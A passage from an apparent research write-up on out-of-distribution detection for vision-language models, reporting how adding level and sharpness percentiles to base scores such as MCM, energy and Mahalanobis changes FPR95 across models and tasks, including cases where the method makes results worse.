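Level provides most of the gain, as expected when the base score discards it. MCM already measures the sharpness of the whole image, so the improvement from adding sharpness probably comes from the patches. Two standard statistical rules for combining the percentiles, Simes's and Fisher's, did slightly better than taking the minimum, at 29.9% and 30.0%.

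The method also makes the choice of base score less important. Across five base scores, the gap between the best and worst average FPR95 shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3. Some of this convergence occurs because the final scores share two of their three components.

The gains were less consistent on other models. De la Jara and colleagues kept all the settings fixed, and the method lowered MCM's average FPR95 by 14.3 points on SigLIP 2 and 8.6 points on PE-Core. But five of the ten tasks got worse, including both ImageNet tasks on SigLIP 2. With maximum similarity as the base score, the average FPR95 on SigLIP 2 rose from 28.8% to 30.3%. Across nine models and three base scores, 55 of 135 results got worse, one of them by 16 points.

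A milder version gives two-thirds of the weight to the base score's percentile and one-third to the lowest percentile. It limited the worst loss to 1.0 point but cut the average gain from 5.7 points to 1.5. These weights were chosen after the failures were known.

On EuroSAT with CLIP, the full method lowers MCM's FPR95 from 99.6% to 65.0% but raises energy's from 16.8% to 24.1%. Sharpness ranks most EuroSAT pairs in the wrong order, so adding it to energy penalises the satellite images that the detector should accept.

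The method needs ID images to compute the percentiles, so it is not zero-shot in the sense used here. A user who has those images could also fit a Mahalanobis score to them. On the same five tasks, the Mahalanobis score alone averaged 40.0%, and adding the level and sharpness percentiles lowered this to 21.7%, the best result in the comparison.
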